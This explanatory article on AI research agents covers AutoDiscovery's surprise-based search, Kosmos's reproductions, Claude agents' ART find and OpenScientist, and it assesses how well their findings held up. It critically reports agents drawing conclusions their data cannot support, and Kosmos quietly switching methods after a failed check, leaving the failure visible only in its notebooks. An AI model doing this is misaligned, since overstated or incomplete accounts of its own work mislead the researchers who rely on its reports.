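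In the July test, models sometimes added a fitted line to a plot when nobody had asked for one. When they did, they were much less likely to notice the flaw.

Other agents don't look at the data in the first place. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that agents building machine-learning models never explored the data on their own, and that most had instructions not to. The researchers then put a deliberately false exploratory analysis in the agents' context. One agent, AIDE, acknowledged it in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of variables in 5%. Ignoring a false analysis did no harm, but there is little reason to think AIDE would have paid more attention to a true one.

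Even agents that do explore are inconsistent. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) reports large differences between repeated runs on the same task. Some runs achieved perfect scores, so the clues must have been in the data. Finding nothing odd in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the data contain nothing odd.

### Knowledge from other fields, and cheap attempts

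In the hospital, the model's general knowledge of clocks suggested a test that a specialist in hospital stays might not have thought of.

SciExplorer drew on background knowledge in a similar way. Before its first wave experiment, it often listed the main theories that might apply and the signature each would leave, such as pulses that keep their shape as they travel. In the quantum experiments, it tested for unusual kinds of coupling between particles as well as the textbook ones. But these ideas all came from physics, the field it was studying. There is less evidence on how often agents bring in a useful idea from a distant field.

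Agents may make unusual connections less often than the breadth of their models' training text suggests. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model on people's preferences narrows its output towards consensus, and that the text it learned from leaves out much of what laboratories know about procedures and failures. If they are right, a model may contain an unusual connection but rarely produce it, and fifty copies of the same agent may propose much the same ten ideas.

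Cheap runs help where the ideas do differ. Suppose an analyst has 50 leads, each with a 2% chance of coming to something. At half a day each, they would take 25 working days, and a sensible analyst wouldn't start. At AutoDiscovery's average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, an agent could try them all in just over an hour, with a 64% chance that at least one would work out. (If none of the 50 effects existed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce two or three false positives.)

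The research institute Ai2 opened its AutoDiscovery agent to the public in February 2026. By late May, researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

### Why reward surprise?

An agent with a budget of 500 hypotheses and no research question needs a way to choose among them. Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise as the criterion, partly because Shi and Evans had found that improbable combinations of ideas often have more scientific impact. The agent could instead ask a language model which hypotheses sound interesting, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that even human scientists disagree a great deal about that. It could also aim for variety, but most of a very large and varied set of hypotheses will be dull.

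Early versions of this idea in artificial intelligence rewarded an agent whenever its prediction of the next observation was wrong, as Amayuelas and colleagues recount. This led to the noisy TV problem. An agent in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next frame, so it keeps collecting the reward and never leaves. Later designs therefore rewarded the rate at which prediction errors shrank, so an agent gained nothing by watching static, which it can't learn to predict better.

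AutoDiscovery's measure, Bayesian surprise, comes from research by Itti and Baldi on what attracts human attention. AutoDiscovery applies it to a language model, so a result counts as surprising if it changes the model's belief, even if it would not surprise a person.

### Turning thirty answers into a measure of surprise

The hypothesis from round 3 was that infusion patients make up an unusually large share of the short stays since March. Before testing it, AutoDiscovery would query its language model 30 times on whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model's word choice is partly random. For example, 27 of the 30 answers might be "true".

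The system turns these answers into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of belief between 0 and 1 is. Beta(a, b) has its mean at a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and the system starts from there. If k₁ is the number of "true" answers before the result, the prior belief is:

Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + 30 − k₁) = Beta(28, 4), with mean 28/32 = 0.875

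Then the test comes back with 6% for both shares. The system asks the same question another 30 times, now with the result in view, and gets "true" only twice. For the posterior belief it pools both sets of answers, where k₂ is the number of "true" answers after the result:

Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (30 − k₁) + (30 − k₂)) = Beta(30, 32), with mean 30/62 = 0.484

Pooling preserves some of the model's prior belief. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method without pooling on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, for which GPT-4o's initial belief was 0.96. After the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the belief based only on its new answers fell to 0.51, close to neutral, compared with 0.74 when pooling was used.

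The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance from the prior to the posterior. If p is the posterior curve and q the prior curve, the distance is:

D = ∫ p(θ) ln[p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the level of belief. For two Beta distributions the integral has an exact solution in terms of the beta function B and the digamma function ψ, both of which are standard in statistical software:

D = ln[B(28, 4)/B(30, 32)] + 2ψ(30) + 28ψ(32) − 30ψ(62)

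= 31.65 + 6.77 + 96.60 − 123.57 = 11.45

The distance is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A distance of 11.45 nats means that the levels of belief plausible after the result were, on a geometric average, about 90,000 times less plausible before it.

A large distance counts as a surprise only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer leans the way it did. With 30 answers each time, a hypothesis that the model first leaned towards calling true counts as surprising only if at most 30 of the 60 pooled answers are "true".

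| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | KL distance (nats) | Counts as surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.484 | 11.4 | Yes |
| 27 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.516 | 9.9 | No |
| 16 | 13 | 0.531 | 0.484 | 0.2 | Yes |

Two extra "true" answers turn a very surprising result into an unsurprising one, yet a result can count as surprising even if the model was undecided both before and after. Even a complete reversal, from 30 "true" answers to none, only lowers the mean from 0.97 to 0.50. The original search used a yes or no as its reward, so the result in the bottom row earned the same reward as the one in the top row.

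The February 2026 version fixes much of this. It replaces the KL distance with the change in the mean, which is easier to interpret, and rewards larger changes more. It also gives the model five possible answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only two, a model that was 75% confident would tend to say "true" nearly every time and look more certain than it was. The model can also decline to answer, which leaves the curve wide and so distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence.

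Ai2's own example comes from breast cancer data that the system explored with oncologists at the Swedish Cancer Institute. One branch began with a broad search for mutations that occur together, then narrowed to patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA and found that mutations in another gene, TP53, were rarer among them than expected by chance. The model's mean belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50, which leans neither way, to 0.82 after the data was analyzed.

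### Choosing where to look next

The system can measure surprise only after a test, so it has to guess where the next surprise might be. To do this it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. Each node in the tree is a hypothesis, and the hypotheses that branch off it are its children.

At each step, the system selects a node to extend, prompts the model for a new child hypothesis, tests it, and adds the outcome to the record of every node on the path back to the root. An unsurprising hypothesis can therefore still get a good score if its descendants are surprising.

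The selection depends on a score called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

UCT = S/N + C × √(2 ln(N_parent)/N)

S is the number of surprises in a branch, N is the number of hypotheses tested there, and N_parent is the number tested in the node the branch grows from. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises. The second favours branches that the system has hardly tried, and the constant C sets the weight of this second term.

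Suppose C is 1 and the hospital search has two branches, one on ward transfers and one on weekend admissions. The transfer branch has produced 8 surprises from 20 hypotheses, and the weekend branch has produced 1 from 5. Counting the parent, there are 26 hypotheses.

| Branch | Surprise rate | Bonus for being little explored | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward transfers | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Weekend admissions | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.34 |

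The system picks weekends, despite their lower success rate. The bonus for that branch shrinks with each test, so if it keeps producing about one surprise in five, the search returns to ward transfers after about seven more hypotheses. If C were 0, the search would never have left ward transfers.

Another rule, progressive widening, determines when to add a child and when to go deeper. A node may have a new child only while it has fewer than k × N^α children, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, a node needs more than 16 visits before it can have a fifth child. The rule produced wide, shallow trees with rather simple hypotheses. The 2026 version drops it and compares each node directly with its own children, which leads to longer chains.

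Questions can become more specific deeper in a tree of hypotheses. In a tree on freshwater fish, one hypothesis at the fifth level was that neighbouring river basins in South America would have more similar rates of evolution than distant ones. A list of standard comparisons probably wouldn't include that.

### How well the search worked

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system in 2025 on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The language model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. They compared the tree search with four simpler strategies that used the same agents and the same measure of surprise:

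- proposing every hypothesis from scratch
- following a single line, with up to 100 earlier hypotheses in view
- greedy search, which always extends the best-scoring branch (C = 0)
- beam search, which keeps only the eight best candidates at each level

The tree search found 5–29% more surprising hypotheses than the other strategies and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. It also kept finding them at about the same rate, while the others found fewer and fewer as they used up their budget.

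Much of tree search's advantage seems to have come from avoiding duplicate hypotheses. The strategies ranked in much the same order when the researchers counted distinct hypotheses and ignored surprise. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, tree search did no better than greedy search. They suspect that o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates to begin with, and that greedy search might still fall behind with a larger budget. With today's models, the choice of search strategy could matter less than the original results suggest.

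In most of the surprises, the model predicted a relationship that the data didn't support. Such a result can be valuable, especially if a whole field expects the same relationship. But a dataset can fail to support a true hypothesis because it is too small or measures the wrong thing, so a "surprisingly absent" relationship is often a weaker finding than it sounds.

### Were people surprised too?

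All these counts are based on the model's own surprise. To find out whether people agreed, the researchers ran the tree search with four rewards on four datasets and showed human raters the hypotheses it produced. One reward was Bayesian surprise. The other three were the share of "yes" answers when the model was asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, whether it was interesting, and whether it was useful.

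| Reward used in the search | Raters surprised | Raters' score for interest (0–1) | Raters' score for usefulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked "is it surprising?" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked "is it interesting?" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked "is it useful?" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in the first column is very large. Asking a model whether something is surprising evidently works much worse than recording what it believes and checking that against the data. This is probably because the direct question picks out hypotheses that sound surprising, many of which people would also doubt and the data would reject.

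The 67% should be interpreted cautiously, though. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but the researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific subject but didn't need any background in the particular dataset, and the typical rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The survey asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so "surprised" seems to mean that their belief disagreed with the data, not that they saw the result and found it surprising.

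The 67% figure may also be slightly off, because the published rates for raters with low, medium and high familiarity are 64%, 66% and 62%, and no average of those can be 67%. These problems are far too small to account for a gap of more than 40 percentage points, but they do mean that the result applies to educated outsiders. A specialist might have known many of the answers already.

In the other two columns, raters found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and about equally useful, so searching for surprise improved neither rating. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this to mean that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. It could equally mean that surprise has little to do with either. For example, a hospital might be surprised to learn that its left-handed patients prefer the third floor but have no use for that finding.

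### Surprising compared with what?

Whether a result counts as surprising depends on the model's beliefs, so the same result can be surprising with one model and routine with another. A well-known effect will count as a discovery if the model's training data didn't cover it. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limitation and say that they are expanding the model's knowledge, which they expect to approach human knowledge as models improve.

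The original system also assessed each prior belief as if the run had just begun, without taking earlier findings into account. Once the hospital agent had found the midnight error, nobody should be surprised that surgical patients discharged at midnight have implausibly short stays. But AutoDiscovery could have counted this as a new discovery, and then counted the same pattern in each of the other wards as another.

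In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, largely the same team, measured how often this happens. They gave the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the original method had counted about 85 surprises per run. Showing the model earlier results removed more than half of these surprises but added a smaller number of new ones, for a net drop of about 37%.

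Human experts gave a somewhat lower estimate. They judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

Rewarding the new kind of surprise did not, on its own, change how many surprises the system found. The search improved only when the system also became more selective about what to test. It now skips hypotheses that earlier results have already made much more or less believable, prefers those least like anything it has tried, and removes duplicates before testing. Together these changes produced 31% more surprises by the stricter measure, or about 41 extra in a run of 500. But a filter against familiar ideas can also block a second look at a finding that deserves one.

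A surprising finding can still be false, even if the system has a better memory. Suppose the model is asked whether patients admitted on the 13th of the month stay longer, and it answers "true" 9 times out of 30. The data then show a difference by chance, with a p-value of 0.03. The model now answers "true" 26 times, its mean belief rises from 0.31 to 0.58, and the search records a surprise. The model was probably right the first time, since improbable claims that pass a test are false more often than probable claims that pass. But the surprise counts as a reward for that branch, which raises its UCT score and makes the system more likely to use its next few queries on the 12th and the 14th.

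## What have such agents found, and has it stood up?

A false surprise like the one about patients admitted on the 13th does little harm if somebody checks it before acting on it. Developers have published agents' findings in genetics, brain science, materials and medicine, and scientists have checked many of them. The checks range from repeating a calculation on the same data to running a laboratory experiment.

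### An odd stretch of DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a large group of Claude agents had found a previously undescribed molecular system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes that direction as a single research brief. The agents had to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In bacteria, a reverse transcriptase often works with a partner protein whose gene is next to its own, so an unfamiliar partner can point to an unfamiliar system.

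The agents ran on the model Claude Mythos 5 for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The run used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

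An agent came across the system that Anthropic announced during a digression from its main task. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it called the sequence "spectacular", because it could see a series of repeats "by eye". A language model reads DNA as a string of letters, so "by eye" means that it recognised the repeats without running a program to look for them. The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

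In their Anthropic preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of searching such databases, using fixed pipelines that miss anomalies outside their preset features. Experts could spot these anomalies, but they can't read billions of sequences. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity and traced the behaviour to signals that respond to repeated DNA. This is better evidence of how the agent detected the repeats than its own remark about seeing them, but it doesn't explain why the agent followed them up. Agents often fail to follow up unexpected findings.

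### What the repeats do

The announcement compared the find to CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR includes an array of repeated DNA with short sequences between the repeats. Each of these sequences guides a cutting enzyme to matching DNA.

Anthropic's scientists named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, arranged in units of about 200 letters. ART resembles CRISPR systems in its layout but lacks the *cas* genes that they carry nearby.

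In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes into an infection. This abundance suggests that the array has a function, but doesn't show what it is.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, but so far none of their experiments has shown the enzyme at work, on these RNAs or on anything else. ART's function is therefore unknown, and nobody has used it to edit a gene.

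A search led by people has gone further. Feng Zhang's team at MIT started from a structural feature of Cas9, CRISPR's cutting enzyme, and found a system that does use RNA as a guide, as MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* reports. Zhang also read Anthropic's preprint and called ART "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

### Is spotting a pattern the easy part?

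Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One argued, in a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute. The article itself concluded that the agents helped with laboratory grunt work but did not make a discovery.

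The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Biologists first noticed its repeats in 1987, and without that observation they would have had nothing to explain. But researchers didn't show until 2012 that they could program the system to cut DNA of their choice. ART is now where CRISPR was in 1987, and most unusual repeats don't lead to gene-editing tools.

Critics also questioned how much of the work was Claude's. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, though, saw a real change, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

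Anthropic's announcement and preprint describe the human role differently. The announcement limits it to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The preprint divides the research into two phases, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and found the repeats. In the second, which included much of the work of interpreting them, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

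ART was also only one of 19 reports. A person who reads 19 reports and picks the best one to test in the laboratory contributes much of the judgement, and one success doesn't show how many of the other 18 would hold up.

### A biologist who says his team already had it

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had found the same pattern earlier and had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

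Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He says the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, but it had not published them. Its members regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre's private Claude account contained dissertation drafts and unpublished analyses of the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

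Anthropic denied it, saying that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", that Anthropic's molecular biology team has no access to them, and that the company knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre still stopped using Claude.

In October he told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same. He said he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field know about these systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system that was similar in some ways.

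Anthropic's preprint appeared on the biology server bioRxiv on 11 October. Mestre's analyses were still unpublished a few days later, so outsiders could not compare the two, as Recul noted.

The dispute gives no reason to doubt that the repeats exist. If Mestre's team saw them independently, the finding is more secure. Mestre's dated files could settle the separate question of who gets credit for seeing them first.

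It is harder to tell whether the agent worked the pattern out itself or had help from its training. The session records show it reading the DNA, counting the repeats and comparing them, as it would if the observation were original. But hints in its training data about repeats near jumbo-phage enzymes might have made it more likely to read that stretch of DNA, and the records would look the same. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's team began sharing its work. If the older model found the repeats, the hints would have been unnecessary, but a failure might only mean that older models are less capable.

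### Kosmos and the cooled mice

The seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues selected from Kosmos's runs are easier to check, because in several cases people had already analysed the same data. Three reproduce findings from manuscripts that Kosmos did not access during the run. The researchers present the other four as new contributions, but they classify only one as a discovery that no human researcher had made. They classify two others as added support for existing findings and the last as a new method of analysis.

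The run on cooled mice was the first reproduction. Kamal and colleagues had switched on a group of brain cells that regulate body temperature. Six mice then cooled to about 22 °C, the researchers kept five others warm, at 36 °C, and six served as controls. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than the controls, so the protection depended on the cold. The researchers also measured many small molecules in the animals' brains, and Kosmos received the data before they had published the results. Its task was to identify the chemical changes that might explain the protection.

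Kosmos singled out nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The cooled brains had less of the raw ingredients for nucleotides but more of the nucleotides themselves. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old components through a process called salvage, which takes less energy than making new ones. Kamal's team had reached much the same conclusion.

For the top 15 molecules, the researchers compared Kosmos's estimates of how much each had risen or fallen with the human estimates. The R² was 0.998, where 1 means that one set of numbers predicts the other exactly. This shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly. Both sets of estimates came from the same measurements, and the difference in a molecule's average level between two groups of mice is simple to calculate, so an R² far below 1 would have meant that somebody had made a mistake. Choosing which molecules matter most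 takes more judgement, and those choices overlapped on nine out of 15.

Kosmos also went beyond the human analysis by testing whether the cells were making nucleotides from scratch. If they were, the products should have varied with the ingredients used in that process. Kosmos found no strong relationship and ruled out the explanation.

The data couldn't support that conclusion. They showed the amount of each molecule at one moment, 30 minutes after the brain cells were switched on, and amounts don't reveal rates. A molecule can build up because cells are making it faster or because they are removing it more slowly. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling the matter would take measurements of how molecules flow through the process over time. Kamal's team had written only that salvage "could support" energy conservation, which was a more cautious claim than the system's.

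### Solar cells and brain wiring

The second reproduction involved perovskite solar cells, which are cheap to make but vary widely in quality. Kosmos received measurements of temperature, humidity and solvent vapour during manufacture, and had to determine how these affect efficiency. Like the team that collected the data, it found that humidity during the heating step mattered most. Cells tended to fail altogether above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air and at temperatures above about 70 °C.

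Kosmos also reported that the more solvent vapour there was in the air during coating, the less current the finished cells produced. The original team had not reported this. Kosmos saw the relationship in 23 cells that had not failed, and the researchers later confirmed it with their own plot of a subset of the devices. The confirmation again relied on cells from the same project, so a batch of new cells would be a stronger test.

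For the third reproduction, Kosmos received wiring data from eight reconstructions of nervous systems in five species, and a broad request to look for common principles. Piazza and colleagues had concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which most neurons have few connections and some have very many. They had also found that longer neurons have more connections, in a regular mathematical proportion. Kosmos reached both conclusions, the second in seven of the eight datasets.

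One of Kosmos's tests gave the wrong answer. After Kosmos rescaled the data, the curves from different species nearly overlapped, but a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were the same. This was probably because, with thousands of neurons, such a test can detect differences too small to matter.

The detailed numbers agreed less well than in the mouse study. The correlation between Kosmos's fitted averages and the published ones was 0.77 for total connections and 0.46 for the number of partners, after the researchers had left two datasets out of each comparison because Kosmos's software returned impossible values. With only six datasets left, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach a p-value below 0.05. Neither figure is therefore strong evidence of agreement, and the case for a successful reproduction depends on the shape of the curves.

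Piazza's preprint was already online when Kosmos ran, so the underlying models might have learned the answer in training. The researchers repeated the run with models whose training data ended before the preprint appeared, and those models also found both results. The ART dispute has no such control.

### A heart protein the collaborators had already found

The best-known of the four "new" contributions links a protein called SOD2 to fibrosis, a scarring of the heart muscle that contributes to heart failure. Kosmos's objective was to identify proteins that cause fibrosis and propose how they do it. The researchers gave it public genetic data and told it which software packages to use.

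The method, Mendelian randomization, relies on the fact that people inherit genetic variants more or less at random. Comparing people with and without a variant that raises the level of a protein is therefore a little like running a randomized trial of a drug that does the same. If the people with the variant have healthier hearts, the protein may be the reason, provided that the variant doesn't affect the heart in some other way.

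Kosmos found 32 proteins that passed a p-value threshold of 3.52 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.05 divided by about 1,420 tests. The same correction would apply to the hospital's twelve comparisons. The main candidate was SOD2, with an estimated effect of −0.231. The negative sign means that people with genetically higher SOD2 had less sign of fibrosis, so the protein appears to protect the heart, even though the paper's heading calls it a "driver" of the disease. Fibrosis was measured indirectly, using a magnetic resonance measurement that also rises with swelling.

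Shriya Reddy and colleagues had run the same kind of analysis by hand. They also ranked SOD2 first, with an effect of −0.258, and 31 of the 32 proteins on their list were also on Kosmos's.

The close match is also the main reason to doubt that the finding was new. Reddy's team was already preparing a manuscript on its result, and Kosmos used the same data with the methods it was told to use, so the match shows that it could do the analysis but gives it little credit for the discovery. Nauffal and colleagues had already reported a correlation between SOD2 levels and fibrosis, and studies in mice had examined the protein's role inside cells. The new part was the genetic evidence that SOD2 circulating in the blood might reduce fibrosis in humans, and Kosmos was at best the second to find it.

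Kosmos did add an explanation of its own. It proposed that one genetic variant alters the spot where a small regulatory RNA, miR-222, attaches to SOD2's messenger RNA, the copy of the gene that the cell uses to make the protein. The researchers found no database that predicted a miR-222 attachment site there. Other work suggests that miR-222 regulates SOD2 but doesn't say where it attaches, so the specific claim remains unsupported. Mitchener and colleagues reported in 2025 that laboratory experiments were under way.

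Kosmos also had a step fail on the way to this result. It first tried to check whether the same variant affects both the protein and the heart, or whether two neighbouring variants are responsible. This failed because of several data problems, including p-values so small that the file stored them as zero. Instead of repairing the code, Kosmos switched to another method, which gave a probability of 0.9999 that the variant is shared. The human analysis gave 0.999999, so the shortcut didn't change the conclusion here. Without that analysis, a reader would have had to find the failed step in the notebooks.

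### A score that partly confirmed itself

In another run, Kosmos had more freedom. It received a table of genetic variants linked to type 2 diabetes, with several kinds of evidence about each, and had to explain how protective variants work. Nobody told it how to rank them, so it invented a score:

Score = P × (1 + C + E)

P is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a variant is the one responsible. C is the number of types of biological data, out of three, that point in the expected direction. E adds one point if the variant is predicted to disrupt the attachment of a protein that controls genes, and another if ChIP-seq experiments, which map where such proteins attach to DNA, support that prediction. The highest possible score is 1 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 6, and the variant rs9379084 reached it. Kosmos concluded that this variant protects people by changing the activity of a nearby gene, *SSR1*.

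Kosmos checked the score by comparing the top fifth of variants with the bottom fifth, and found that the top group had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often. But ChIP-seq support is part of the score, so variants that have it tend to rank higher whether or not the ranking is any good. A proper check would use evidence that the score doesn't include.

The researchers came closer to that by consulting a public resource that estimates how genetically predicted gene activity relates to disease. Among the genes in that region, only *SSR1* had a clear association with diabetes. This is more persuasive than Kosmos's own check, though public genetic resources often draw on the same studies. It also doesn't rule out that rs9379084, which changes the sequence of a protein, protects people through that protein rather than through *SSR1*.

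The researchers say that a specialist independently analysed each of the seven discoveries, but that independence is limited because Kamal and Reddy, for example, also co-wrote the Kosmos paper. The seven discoveries are also highlights, but reviewers judged about a fifth of the statements they sampled from three Kosmos reports to be wrong.

### OpenScientist's test on other patients

In *OpenScientist*, a March 2026 preprint, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues tested an agent's hypotheses on patients from outside the original dataset. The agent, also called OpenScientist, is open-source and goal-driven, investigating biomedical questions set by scientists. Specialists evaluated the results of the preprint's four case studies.

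In the first, the researchers specified the analysis beforehand. The agent had to find which blood measurement best predicts whether a brain scan will show amyloid, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. It chose %ptau217, the share of another protein, tau, that carries a chemical tag at one position. Alzheimer's researchers already regarded this form of tau as one of the best blood markers, so the result is better evidence that the agent can analyze data competently than that it can discover something new.

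In the second, the agent built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood, and the model performed about as well as published ones. In the third, the agent used gene activity in neurons with tangles of tau to suggest that tau damage goes along with a change in the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments in which cells break down waste. Gene activity alone can't confirm this, so somebody would have to measure the acidity.

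The fourth case study had the strongest design. The agent generated hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and these held up when the researchers tested them in an external cohort, a separate group of patients. The researchers also included randomised controls, which contain no real signal, and the agent distinguished the real signal from the randomised data.

The two checks catch different mistakes. An external cohort helps rule out patterns that arose by chance in the first group of patients. A randomised control shows whether the system would report something convincing whatever data it received. An agent could pass the first check on its best few hypotheses and still fail the second by producing equally confident reports about noise.

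For the invented hospital, the external cohort would be another hospital's records. The midnight error would appear there only if that hospital had the same software problem, so a true finding can fail this test when it depends on local circumstances. A disease mechanism should hold across groups of patients, so the test suits findings about myeloma much better than it suits clerical errors.

### What students got out of AutoDiscovery

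The systems' developers or close collaborators chose most of these cases. A class at the University of Washington in spring 2026 gives a better idea of what happens when other people bring their own data. Twenty-five student teams each proposed a dataset and a question. Instructors and Ai2 researchers selected ten projects, and those teams used AutoDiscovery for several weeks. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reports that the results varied considerably and describes four of the projects, including one on battery ageing.

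AutoDiscovery found an apparent exception to a decades-old chemistry rule in one group's data from six million simulations of polymers, which are long chain molecules. Atoms in a molecule share electrons, so an atom's charge depends on how chemists divide the electrons among the atoms. According to the rule, the two standard methods of dividing them disagree most about atoms that attract electrons strongly, such as oxygen and nitrogen. Students traced the rule to the paper that first documented it and found no published explanation for the exception.

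The exception could be real, or it could come from the setup of these particular simulations. Running both methods on a different set of polymers would help show which, and would not require laboratory work.

Another group designs proteins that switch on only under light by inserting a light-sensitive segment into an existing protein. The segment works only in the right spot, and testing designs one by one in the laboratory is slow, so the group's students asked AutoDiscovery what distinguishes the insertions that work. Its best hypothesis was that the segment should attach to the protein at a few strong points rather than many weak ones.

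The students then compared this with their own laboratory results, and the pattern held for every design they had tested. It also agreed with a long-established principle of protein binding, which makes the hypothesis more believable but less new. A more demanding test would be to use the rule to predict which untested designs will work and which will fail, then build some of each.

The reactor group had the worst experience of any group when it used AutoDiscovery to analyse 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. The group then had one of the better experiences with a dataset of real reactor measurements, which yielded about 15 leads that might be worth following up. The students sorted these by whether they made physical sense and compared the strongest with the literature.

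The students blamed the simulated numbers, because AutoDiscovery measures surprise against expectations about the real world. They may be partly right. Those expectations cover real reactors but include little about which configurations somebody chose to simulate, so a pattern created by that choice could easily look surprising. However, AutoDiscovery found a promising lead in the polymer data, which also came from simulations. The two reactor datasets probably also differed in their variables and in how well their columns were described, so we can't conclude from this comparison that simulation alone made the difference.

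### From a second calculation to an experiment

The findings look different when sorted by the strongest check that each has passed.

| Strongest check so far | Findings | What the check supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement and the literature | Polymer charges; the 15 reactor leads; tau and lysosomes | The ideas are plausible enough to pursue | Whether any of them is true |
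| A second analysis of the same data | Cooled mice; solar cells; brain wiring; SOD2 | The agent's main results agree with those of human analysts | Whether new data would give the same results, and why |
| Other data | *SSR1* and diabetes; the myeloma hypotheses | The pattern is not peculiar to the agent's dataset | What causes it |
| Laboratory results | Light-sensitive proteins; ART's repeats | Working designs fit the rule; the array produces RNA | Whether the rule predicts new designs; what ART does |

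A finding's place in the bottom row applies to a particular claim, which may be modest. Anthropic's experiments support the claim that ART's array produces short RNAs, but not the comparison with gene editing that attracted most of the attention. The myeloma hypotheses have no laboratory confirmation, but unlike the two findings in the bottom row, they faced a test that could have shown the agent's whole approach to be unreliable.

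The second row has the most impressive numbers but some of the weakest evidence. An R² of 0.998, or 31 shared proteins out of 32, rules out many errors in the agent's code. But if the original mice were unusual, or the genetic data had a hidden bias, the human and the agent would both be wrong by almost the same amount.

The patterns have held up better than the mechanisms proposed to explain them. The repeats, the humidity effect and the link between SOD2 and the heart all passed the checks that people made. But one explanation needed measurements that the mouse data didn't contain, another relied on an attachment site that no database predicts, and nobody has yet shown that the enzyme in ART's explanation works.

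## How often are their statements correct?

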